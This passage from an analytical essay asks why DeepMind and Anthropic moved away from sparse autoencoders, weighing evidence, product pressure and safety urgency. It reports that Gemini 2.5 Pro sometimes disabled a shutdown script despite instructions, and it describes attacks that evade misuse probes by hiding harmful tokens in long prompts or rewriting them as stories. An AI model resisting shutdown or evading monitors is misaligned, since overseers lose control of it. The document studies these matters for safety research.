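Researchers' statements alone, even honest ones, are not enough to decide between the explanations. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* repeats a warning that researchers in surveys and interviews may overlook outside influences on their own agendas. A scientist may sincerely give a technical reason for a choice that the budget had already limited.

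Publication counts can also mislead, because a lab that publishes less about SAEs may have changed only its publication policy. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found signs that leading companies and universities published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons.

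Growth in the field distorts the count in the other direction. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the number of AI safety papers at the venues it covers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The number grew 2.2 times between 2024 and 2025, so a method whose papers only doubled that year would have made up a smaller share of the field. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, so comparisons between companies and universities need a similar correction. A method's share of one group's papers is a better measure than a raw count.

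Dates need the same care, because a change can begin long before it is announced. Lindsey's update came out on 3 December 2026 but describes a shift "over the past year".

### The three explanations

The shared-evidence explanation is that groups changed course because of test results available to all of them. The safety-urgency explanation is that more capable models and real incidents made near-term safety work pressing. The product-pressure explanation is that each group did what its own business needed.

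Product pressure takes four forms. The first is running cost, since a company that monitors a popular model pays for every token it checks. Second, a company may need particular features for a model it sells, such as a reliable misuse detector, and this can draw researchers away from open-ended work. Third, a company that sells interpretability itself has to offer methods its customers can use. Fourth, a company may need safety evidence in time for a release, or want to protect its reputation.

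Commercial pressure can give a company a reason to drop SAEs if it pays to run them, or to keep them if it sells tools built on them. "Commercial pressure" can therefore explain any outcome if the analyst chooses the kind of pressure afterwards. The explanation is testable only if the analyst names the pressure before looking at what the company did.

The commercial case for interpretability was weak to begin with. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Interpretability accounted for 24% of them, and most of those were Anthropic's. They also asked how each kind of research might help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators or the usefulness of its models. They thought few customers would notice progress in interpretability,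 although it could attract technical staff. It might help a company comply with rules that require explainable decisions, but it might also hasten such rules. Understanding models better could help improve them, though only indirectly. They suggested that Anthropic's values and history might explain its heavy investment better than general incentives do.

If that is right, companies took up SAEs without a strong commercial reason. Product pressure can then explain the move away from SAEs only if conditions changed, for example because budgets tightened, research and product teams began working more closely, or companies found a new use for interpretability in products.

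### What to look for

The three explanations lead to different expectations on five points.

| | Shared evidence | Product pressure | Safety urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after the results of early 2025, in most groups at once | Around launches, budget decisions or fundraising, at different times in each company | After incidents or jumps in capability |
| Stated reasons | Particular test results | Cost, customers or deadlines, if the company admits them | Incidents, and models that are harder to monitor |
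| Replacement method | The one that tests best, even if it costs more | The one that is cheapest or sells best, even if it tests worse | The one that is ready now, even if it explains little |
| Remaining SAE use | Discovery, but not detection or steering | Wherever it is cheap or customers pay for it | Wherever it helps to investigate incidents |
| Groups with no product | Change in the same way | Carry on, unless they depend on companies | Change if they share the concern |

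Timing is often ambiguous, as with Anthropic's announcement. In late October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had filed an S-1, which US companies submit before offering shares to the public. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Lindsey's update followed three days later. This sequence fits both safety urgency and a company protecting its reputation before a share sale. Neither event can have started a shift that had been under way for a year, though either could have affected when Anthropic announced it.

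Every lab would like to be known for following the evidence, so when a lab gives a scientific reason for moving away from sparse autoencoders, that is only weak support for the shared-evidence explanation. An admission that the method cost too much, or that staff were needed for a launch, would be stronger support for commercial pressure because a company has little to gain from making it.

The shared-evidence explanation also assumes that groups paid attention to one another's results. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that industry-funded AI papers increasingly cite other industry-funded papers and cite fewer papers without such funding. A public academic result could therefore have little influence inside a company. This matters less for the main SAE tests, since DeepMind researchers worked on two of them.

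Groups with no product are the most useful comparison, but most universities also have less computing power than the companies and no access to the internals of the most capable models. If universities kept using SAEs after the companies stopped, product pressure could explain why the companies stopped. But universities might just as well have continued because they had less reason to worry about models they could not study, or fewer resources to try something new.

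### Why cost confuses the comparison

In most of the detection tests, a linear probe was both cheaper and more accurate than an SAE. A lab that follows the evidence will choose the probe, and so will a lab that wants to save money. Because both explanations predict a switch from SAEs to probes, the switch alone doesn't support one over the other.

A rough calculation shows that the extra computation needed to run an SAE instead of a linear probe depends on how many latents the SAE has. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, each activation list has 3,584 entries, so a linear probe needs 3,584 multiplications per token. An SAE encoder needs that many for each latent, which comes to about 59 million with 16,384 latents and about 3.6 billion with a million. The model itself needs roughly one multiplication per parameter, or 9 billion per token. The smaller SAE would therefore add less than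 1% to the computation per token, and the larger one about 40%.

A company could also avoid most of this computation. In the original and JumpReLU designs, the encoder can compute each latent separately, so a monitor that needs 20 known latents can skip the rest and do about 72,000 multiplications. The TopK design does not allow this, because it has to compare all the latents to find the largest. The amount of computation is a plausible reason to avoid computing every latent in a large dictionary on every token, but a poor reason to avoid monitoring a few chosen ones.

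Delaney and colleagues describe the same kind of overlap in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. A company's enthusiasm for it is therefore weak evidence of whether the company cares more about safety or sales.

We can get around this problem by looking for decisions where cost and accuracy favor different methods. If a lab replaces SAEs with something more expensive, such as a second language model trained to describe activations in words, saving on computation cannot be the main motive. If it adopts a cheaper method that did worse in its own tests, product pressure becomes much more likely. An audit before a release covers far less text than a live monitor, so a lab that drops SAEs even from its audits is probably not doing so because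 of running costs. A lab that keeps them only for audits could be following the evidence on discovery or avoiding the cost of live monitoring.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

In process tracing, a "hoop" test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible. For shared evidence to explain a lab's move away from SAEs, the lab must have known the results before it made the move. If a lab had stopped training SAEs in the summer of 2024, the papers of early 2025 could not be the reason. The lab might have had similar results of its own, but those would not count as shared evidence. Passing the test proves little, because by mid-2025 every lab had access to the papers, whatever its motives.

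A "smoking gun", by contrast, might be an internal message in which a manager takes researchers off SAEs because a product launch needs them. Finding one would strongly support product pressure, but not finding one would mean little, since companies rarely publish such messages. Most evidence is weaker than either kind and shifts the balance only slightly.

Bayes' theorem puts this reasoning into numbers. The updated probability of an explanation *H* after seeing a piece of evidence *e* is

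$$P(H \mid e) = \frac{P(H)\,P(e \mid H)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(e \mid H_j)}$$

where the sum in the denominator covers all the competing explanations. Suppose that exactly one of the three was the main reason for a group's pivot, and that each starts with a probability of one third. The chances in the next table are invented for illustration.

| Test | Chance of finding it if the explanation is true | Chance if another is true | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
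|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the group knew the results first (shared evidence) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 44% | 6% |
| Smoking gun: a message about a launch (product pressure) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 91% | 29% |

Passing the hoop test raises the explanation's probability from 33% to only 44% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.60)). Failing lowers it to 6% (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40 + 0.40)), which nearly eliminates the explanation. Finding the smoking-gun message raises the probability of product pressure from 33% to 91%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 29%.

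The calculation leaves out combined causes. A manager who already wanted to save money might have felt free to cut sparse autoencoder research only after reading the negative results. In that case the results and the wish to save money were both necessary, and evidence for one would not count against the other. An analyst can add this possibility as a fourth explanation with its own predictions.

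### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose five groups each say the test results persuaded them. Assume the chance of a group saying this is 0.6 if shared evidence was the main reason and 0.3 under either alternative, since labs with other motives may also prefer to give a scientific reason. One such statement raises the probability of shared evidence from 33% to 50%.

Each statement doubles the odds of shared evidence against each alternative. If the five statements were independent, together they would make shared evidence 32 times as likely as either alternative, and its probability would be 32 / (32 + 1 + 1), or 94%.

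But the groups influence one another. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the case studies that had shaped his thinking. Suppose each later group copies the first with probability *r* and otherwise decides for itself. Once the first group has cited the results, the chance that a later group also cites them is *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.6 under shared evidence and *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.3 under the alternatives. As *r* rises, these chances get closer, so another group citing the results does less to distinguish the explanations.

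| Chance that a later group just follows the first | Probability of shared evidence after five statements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 57% |
| 1 | 50% |

The inflated figure also skews later conclusions, even when better evidence turns up. Suppose someone finds the message about the launch, and assume that all the groups acted for the same reason. An analyst who had treated the five statements as independent would still favor shared evidence, at 60% to 38% for product pressure, because they had counted a single statement five times. An analyst who had assumed complete copying would now put product pressure at 87%.

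### How little a ranking of five can show

Another approach is to rank the groups by how much they depend on selling AI, and again by how far they moved away from SAEs. If product pressure was the cause, the two rankings should match. The five entries (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Goodfire and the academic groups) can be ordered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. If every order is equally likely, the rankings would match perfectly by chance with probability 1/120, or about 0.8%.

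One or two doubtful placements would make a perfect match much weaker evidence. Four other orders differ from a perfect match by one swap of neighbours, so a match at least that close arises by chance in 5 of 120 cases, or 4.2%. If we also accept orders two such swaps away, the figure is 14 in 120, or nearly 12%.

Several placements are doubtful. Goodfire might be the most exposed, but Anthropic and OpenAI might rank higher if exposure is measured by income from the models they study. Google DeepMind could rank near the top because of its products, or lower because its parent company has other income. An analyst who tries six defensible rankings has a 5% chance that one will perfectly match the ranking of pivots by luck. The ranking of pivots is just as open to argument, because a group may have changed its goal a great deal while keeping nearly the same tool.

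Even a perfect match with commercial exposure could reflect either commercial pressure or concern about safety. The companies that earn the most from AI models also tend to have the most capable ones, and so the most reason to worry about safety. A dated record of one group's decision can therefore be more useful than a comparison of all five.

### What larger samples show about industry influence

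Researchers in other fields have studied industry influence in samples far larger than five. The best evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

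The review expresses its results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that an outcome was 1.27 times as common in sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
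| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 | Not stated |

The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion. The other figures show that sponsored studies favoured the sponsor's product more often, and that their conclusions matched their results less often. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment.

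*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders, to account for the possibility that companies sponsor trials of better drugs. For instance, Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three with other funding. Across the sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

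Oostrom concluded that most of this gap arose because sponsors were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well. The gap narrowed when she added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. She found no sign in the available data that sponsors had chosen designs that favoured their drugs.

These effect sizes do not transfer to SAEs. A drug company gains when its product looks good, but Google DeepMind published poor results for a tool it had invested heavily in. Ordinary sponsorship bias would have favored good results, so the negative ones are more credible. The medical pattern applies more directly to a company that sells interpretability and reports that its own methods work.

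Selective publication is the part most likely to carry over. AI companies decide which results to release, and interpretability research has no equivalent of required registration. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may withhold safety research that also improves its models, because publishing it would help competitors. The public record could therefore lack both embarrassing failures and commercially valuable successes.

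Moving away from sparse autoencoders was a decision about what to study, so research on how topics are chosen is more relevant here than research on trial results. The University of Sydney (2018) described a review of 36 articles on corporate influence over research agendas. In 19 of them, industry tended to favour research that could lead to something it could sell. However, *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* also cites studies that found no significant skewing of university research.

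*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from leading journals. Public records showed that 49% of the papers had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% disclosed such a tie anywhere in the text. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. One would expect this pattern if companies steered attention away from their products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not show that funding caused it, because companies may also seek out scientists who already prefer those topics.

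Ties to industry are common in natural language processing research too. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers in the field, but left open whether these conflicts affect the papers' findings.

The study closest to this question, by Strauss and colleagues, compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives. But the universities' share was only 6%, so groups with no model to sell neglected the same areas almost as much. Strauss and colleagues also point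 to a belief, common in both companies and universities, that the greatest danger comes from the model itself. Their data cannot separate that belief from commercial motives, just as a ranking of five groups cannot separate safety urgency from product pressure.

Even a well-established bias explains only part of what happens in individual cases. If sponsorship caused all of Cochrane's 1.27 ratio, about one in five favourable sponsored results would be favourable because of the sponsorship (0.27 / 1.27 = 0.21), and the rest would have been favourable anyway. The research on industry influence is a good reason to give product pressure a serious starting probability, but it cannot replace evidence about what a particular lab knew, spent and decided.

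## Google DeepMind: from negative results to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly explained its change of course twice, first when it cut back on SAEs and again when it gave up on full reverse-engineering. This makes its reasons easier to check than those of most groups. But some of the people who built its SAEs also built misuse detectors for Gemini, Google's main language model, so the team also had a product to consider. To judge whether the stated reasons or the product mattered more, we also need the dates.

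### What the team measured in 2024

The team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on SAEs. János Kramár, one of its researchers, lists posts from that period on two new designs, Gated SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs. The researchers hoped SAEs would make any activation readable and so make most other interpretability work easier. Like most of the field, they judged progress mainly by how well SAEs reconstructed activations.

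The team later called this a tactical mistake in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody expected it or knew what researchers could do with a somewhat smaller error. The team felt it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda was similarly critical of the first half of 2024, and said the research became much more productive once the team asked what it could do with the technique.

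This account helps explain why the team kept investing in a method whose weaknesses it had already published. The team's measure of progress kept improving, and only a different kind of test could show that the improvement did not help much. However, the team wrote the account after changing course, and people often remember their decisions as more orderly than they were.

### The decision of March 2025

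In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that the team would do less research on understanding and improving SAEs. They cited negative results from their own work and other groups', and they thought the few clear successes were rather contrived. Some involved simple concepts that an SAE can easily capture, such as whether text is a regular expression (a pattern programmers use to search text).

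The team thought the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense when it seemed they might transform every other kind of interpretability. Because that now looked unlikely, the team thought the field had somewhat overinvested, even if SAEs were still useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. It would consider returning to SAEs if it found an important and tractable research direction, or if there was significant progress on their core flaws. In the meantime, it planned to compare different versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

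None of these plans had an obvious link to a product launch. Smith and colleagues discussed cost mainly as a research problem, wondering whether much cheaper SAEs of slightly lower quality might be worthwhile. The remark closest to products was about the linear probes, which had worked so well that the team expected them to have many practical uses as cheap monitors for advanced models.

Commercial needs may also have influenced which test the team took seriously, even if they didn't affect the result. The team wanted a task that it could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an edge. It chose detecting harmful requests, which is also what a company needs a misuse monitor to do. Marks complained that researchers had often chosen tasks on which interpretability had little chance of helping, and Nanda agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better.

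### What the December statement added

The team gave up its larger goal more gradually. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. The team formally announced the change on 1 December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describing it as a shift over the past year.

Some of the reasons extend the March argument. The team was disappointed with ambitious work, including its own. SAEs still had large reconstruction errors, and these showed no sign of going away. The team acknowledged one contrary result, in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, but noted that they were worse when the data was only in English.

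Other reasons concern how models had changed. Most interpretability methods study how a model produces a single token, while newer models write out long chains of reasoning and act through tools. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind's researchers estimated that a model with about 50 layers can perform about 100 sequential steps while producing one token, and about 100,000 over 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A circuit that explains one token may therefore miss most of the computation behind an answer. This is a reason to doubt that any current method can fully reverse-engineer a model, a doubt the SAE results alone could not justify.

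The newer models also did things worth studying directly, such as recognising that they were being tested. The team gives most weight to research that becomes useful within about ten years. It particularly values work that would help if AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), arrives in two to five years. Here the team itself gives the safety-urgency explanation, which was not among its main reasons in March.

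The new approach starts with a problem that must be solved for AGI to go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently under test. Researchers then pick a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that tracks progress on the larger problem. They should choose problems where experience with model internals gives them an advantage, and try the simplest methods first. The team's leading example was Anthropic's use of simple steering to stop a model from acting as if it was being tested, at which SAEs had done no better.

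An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates this approach. The model was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script even after being told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. Tools for examining the inside of such a large model are expensive, so the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, and the team ended the investigation without looking inside the model. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

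SAEs still have a place in this approach. Two researchers supervised by the team were using them to study why models make things up, and unexpectedly found latents that seemed to track whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. Changing these latents could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have declined to answer, or refuse a simple question it could otherwise answer. The team allows this kind of open exploration but tries to limit it to about two weeks, after which the researchers should look for a measurable result that confirms their findings.

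The team anticipated the suspicion that it was trying to prove itself useful to Google. It replied that it had a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact, and that people outside the AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for much the same approach. The outsiders' agreement is stronger evidence than the team's denial, because they have no model to sell, while a team under commercial pressure would probably deny it. If the chance of a denial were 0.7 under commercial pressure and 0.9 under each of the other two explanations, the denial would lower the probability of commercial pressure only from 33% to 28%.

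### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A monitor has to check every request, even though very few are attacks. Another language model can do this well, but they note that one as capable as Gemini could double the cost of serving it. A probe adds very little cost because it reuses activations that Gemini has already computed.

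Long prompts were the main difficulty. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and training a probe on prompts of that length cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers wanted probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

A simplified example shows why this is hard. Suppose a linear probe gives each harmless token a score of −1 and each harmful token a score of 5, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. A 60-token prompt with 50 harmful tokens averages 4, so the probe flags it. If an attacker hides the same 50 tokens in 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to almost −1 and the probe misses the attack. Using the highest score instead of the average would catch it, but then a single misjudged token could set off a false alarm, which is more likely in a long prompt.

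The researchers' preferred design averages the scores over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. Ten harmful tokens in a row average 5, while one misjudged token among nine harmless ones averages −0.4. The actual probe also learns how much weight to give each token.

The next table compares it with other classifiers. In the overall error, a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

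| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks rewritten as stories | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, which learns which tokens matter | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
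| Preferred design, ten-token averages | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.41% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The preferred probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall performance at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automatically improving programs, found another design that did about as well, with an overall error of 2.53%.

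False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack and all requests were short, a million requests would include 100 attacks. The preferred probe, which missed 8.58% of short attacks, would catch about 91 of them. It would also flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about 1.3% of its alarms would be real.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, and performed best when the probe passed on about 8% of requests. The margins of error were wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving in cost.

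Even so, the preferred probe design missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and every method missed some attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. Their findings nevertheless informed the probes that Google deployed in public versions of Gemini.

The main comparison did not include an SAE, so it is not further evidence against SAEs. The team did choose a method partly for its running cost, and said so. But cost better explains why the team used probes instead of a second language model than why it abandoned SAEs, since a monitor that reads only a few chosen latents can also be cheap to run.

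### Whether the product work came first

By 25 May 2025, six months before the team announced its change of goal, Google DeepMind had advertised jobs in a new applied interpretability subteam that would use models' internals to make them safer in production. According to Google DeepMind, Arthur Conmy would run the subteam under Nanda, and it would probably build and test probes against cyber misuse. Engineers had already done the hard work of making activations accessible in the highly optimised code that runs the company's models. *Arthur Conmy*, a profile by the training programme MATS, describes him as one of the core engineers who first added probes to Gemini.

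| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | New SAE designs and the first Gemma Scope | – |
| March 2025 | Lower priority for SAE research | Tool |
| By May 2025 | Hiring for applied work, with probes planned | Use |
| July 2025 | Nanda doubts the most ambitious goal | Goal, informally |
| 1 December 2025 | Statement of pragmatic interpretability | Goal |
| 22 December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | – |
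| January 2026 | Paper on probes for Gemini | Use |

So the team was planning production work well before it changed its stated goal, and the December statement partly described what it was already doing. The engineering must have started some time before the advertisement, but it is unclear whether it started before the team decided in March to cut back on SAEs.

If it did start earlier, the team would have had a practical reason to compare SAEs with probes, but the probes would still have performed better. The team was recruiting new people for the applied subteam, not simply moving its SAE researchers to product work. Conmy, Kramár and Nanda worked on both the Gemini probes and the next large set of SAEs.

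### Why the team released more SAEs

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* came out nine months after the team cut back on SAE research. The release covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, a basic and a chat version in each of five sizes. For selected layers, the dictionaries have up to about a million latents. It also includes transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate one component of a model to make its computation easier to follow. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the company said the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

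The team explained the release by saying that others wanted the tools. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) cites a surge of work that used SAEs to study models' behaviour and trace their computations. In the announcement, the team said that it had given fundamental SAE research lower priority but hoped the tools would be useful to the community. The release would have been a strange use of resources if the team had simply concluded that SAEs do not work. It would also have been strange if the team were under orders to save money or serve Gemini, since it gave the tools away and they analyse a different family of models, Gemma.

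This fits the March decision better than it first appears, because that decision was about research to improve SAEs. The release also addresses flaws the team had found or discussed. The team used a version of the Matryoshka method to reduce feature absorption. Every SAE for a base model also has a counterpart trained further for the chat version, a step that had helped in the March experiment.

Google DeepMind's recommendation of some of the new SAEs for finding features to use in steering fits the evidence less well, because simpler methods had usually done better at steering towards a known concept. The release may also have benefited the company by improving its reputation for openness and encouraging researchers to study Gemma. Those benefits would be a kind of product pressure in favour of SAEs, which would explain the release but not why the team had cut back on the research.

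### Whether short-term tests crowd out understanding

Several critics thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that asking how research will have an impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. He worried that work on practical problems would replace the search for principles that explain intelligence, and might shift toward producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

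The team had already partly conceded the point. It thought undirected research might well produce the most important insights, and its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But it expected researchers to do too much of it anyway, because many of them enjoy it most. The team intended the two-week limit to make people decide whether to continue, and they could carry on if they saw progress. Rohin Shah, who had worked on the March experiment, added in the discussion that most progress comes from modest steps, and that several of these together could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could prove in advance that they would.

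The statement includes an example that supports the critics. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character, and only then ran practical tests. The DeepMind team acknowledged that starting with a proxy task might have led nowhere, but thought Lindsey's group could explore more freely because the group had unusually good judgement and early access to new models. Most university researchers don't have that access, so this reply is less reassuring for them.

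David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, made a case similar to Ngo's in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), using Galileo's telescope as an example. In the early 1600s, Venetian craftsmen sold lenses for spectacles, and Galileo used such lenses to build a telescope that could spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, with no practical purpose, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI now offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is, whether or not the answer is useful.

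A reader objected that Galileo was trying to settle a major scientific dispute about the Earth's place in the universe. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The revised story is closer to the DeepMind team's idea of exploring where discoveries are likely. It also depends on a practical industry that had already made good lenses. But Galileo would have struggled to name a proxy task connected to any problem his employers wanted solved, and the team's reply does not fully address cases like his.

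Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is more concerned with how researchers choose which projects to continue. Work on a model's internals takes extra effort, yet the pragmatic approach judges it against simpler methods on the same practical measure. Researchers continue projects that improve the measure and may drop ones that teach them something about the model but lose to a simple baseline. Yogesh fears that improving the measure will become the only recognised form of progress.

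In its December statement, the team addressed this by counting some tests of understanding as proxy tasks. These include trying to uncover a hidden goal, as in Anthropic's auditing exercise, or to predict which small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. The team also warned that people can become too good at a proxy task without solving the real problem. These precautions help only if the team keeps projects that produce good explanations but fail to beat a baseline. Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of ambitious interpretability the same week as the statement.

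### How well each explanation fits

| Point of comparison | What happened | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The team cut SAE research within weeks of the main test results, and was planning product work by May | Shared evidence for the tool, unclear for the use |
| Stated reasons | Test results in March, with more capable models and possible early AGI added in December | Shared evidence, then also safety urgency |
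| Replacement method | Simple probes and prompts, which usually tested better and cost less | Any of the three |
| Remaining SAE use | Discovery and tools for other researchers | Mostly shared evidence |

Shared evidence best explains the change of tool. The team published a detailed account of the failure of a method it had invested in heavily, cited similar failures elsewhere, and kept SAEs for the kind of work they had done well in. This explanation also passes the hoop test easily, because the team's own members had produced some of the results. That also makes DeepMind a poor test of whether published evidence can persuade a group that did not help produce it.

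The team changed its goal for at least two reasons. Disappointing results made full reverse-engineering look less likely to succeed, and the possibility of AGI arriving soon made the team less willing to wait. Either reason could have been enough, and the December statement does not show which mattered more. Product pressure is a weaker explanation here, because much of the new programme, such as investigating why a model resisted shutdown, has no direct commercial use.

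Product needs are much more visible in how the team applies its work. The researchers designed their probes to meet Google's need for a monitor that used little enough compute to check every request and rarely flagged harmless ones. But the monitor also protects people from cyberattacks, so there are both safety and commercial motives for building it. In the December companion piece, Google DeepMind's researchers also gave a scientific reason for such work, which is that seeing whether other people use a method is a good check on whether it helps.

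The team has continued to work on Gemini in 2026. Google DeepMind has published a series of informal updates on "interpretability and adjacent areas", including one on where Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from. In June, Engels, McDougall and other team members released a paper with colleagues outside the team. The wider scope and the focus on a commercial model match the December plan, but they would look much the same if the company had asked for more work on its product.

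The conditions that the team set in March 2025 offer a better test. If someone fixed the main flaws in SAEs and the team resumed the research, that would support its claim to have followed the evidence. If the team still stayed away, safety urgency or product pressure would become a more likely reason.

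## Anthropic: from full decomposition to audits and monitors

Anthropic announced its change of goal on 3 December 2026, a year and two days after Google DeepMind, but it kept using SAEs. By September 2025, before DeepMind's announcement, it had already begun using interpretability to check a commercial model before release. Whether Anthropic was slow to change therefore depends on whether we judge it by its tool, its goal or its use of results.

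### Circuit tracing kept the larger goal alive

In March 2025, within days of DeepMind's negative results, Anthropic published its most ambitious attempt yet to reverse-engineer a model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) explains the method, which researchers use to try to work out how some concepts lead to others and finally to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

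The researchers trained transcoders to imitate the model's blocks of neurons, using 30 million latents for Haiku. For each prompt, they replaced the real blocks with the transcoders and added a correction for the transcoders' errors. They also froze the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Under these conditions, one latent's direct effect on a later one is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a latent with a strength of 2 and a connection weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the later latent. The researchers kept the strongest effects and drew them as a graph.

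In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Latents for Texas and latents about capitals together led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently worked out the state as a step towards the answer. DeepMind's detection tests did not cover using latents to trace such steps, so Anthropic could accept those results and still consider sparse dictionaries promising.

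But the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It did not explain how the model computed its attention patterns, and anything the transcoders missed went into the correction unexplained. Each graph also covered a single prompt, so a general claim about the model required many graphs.

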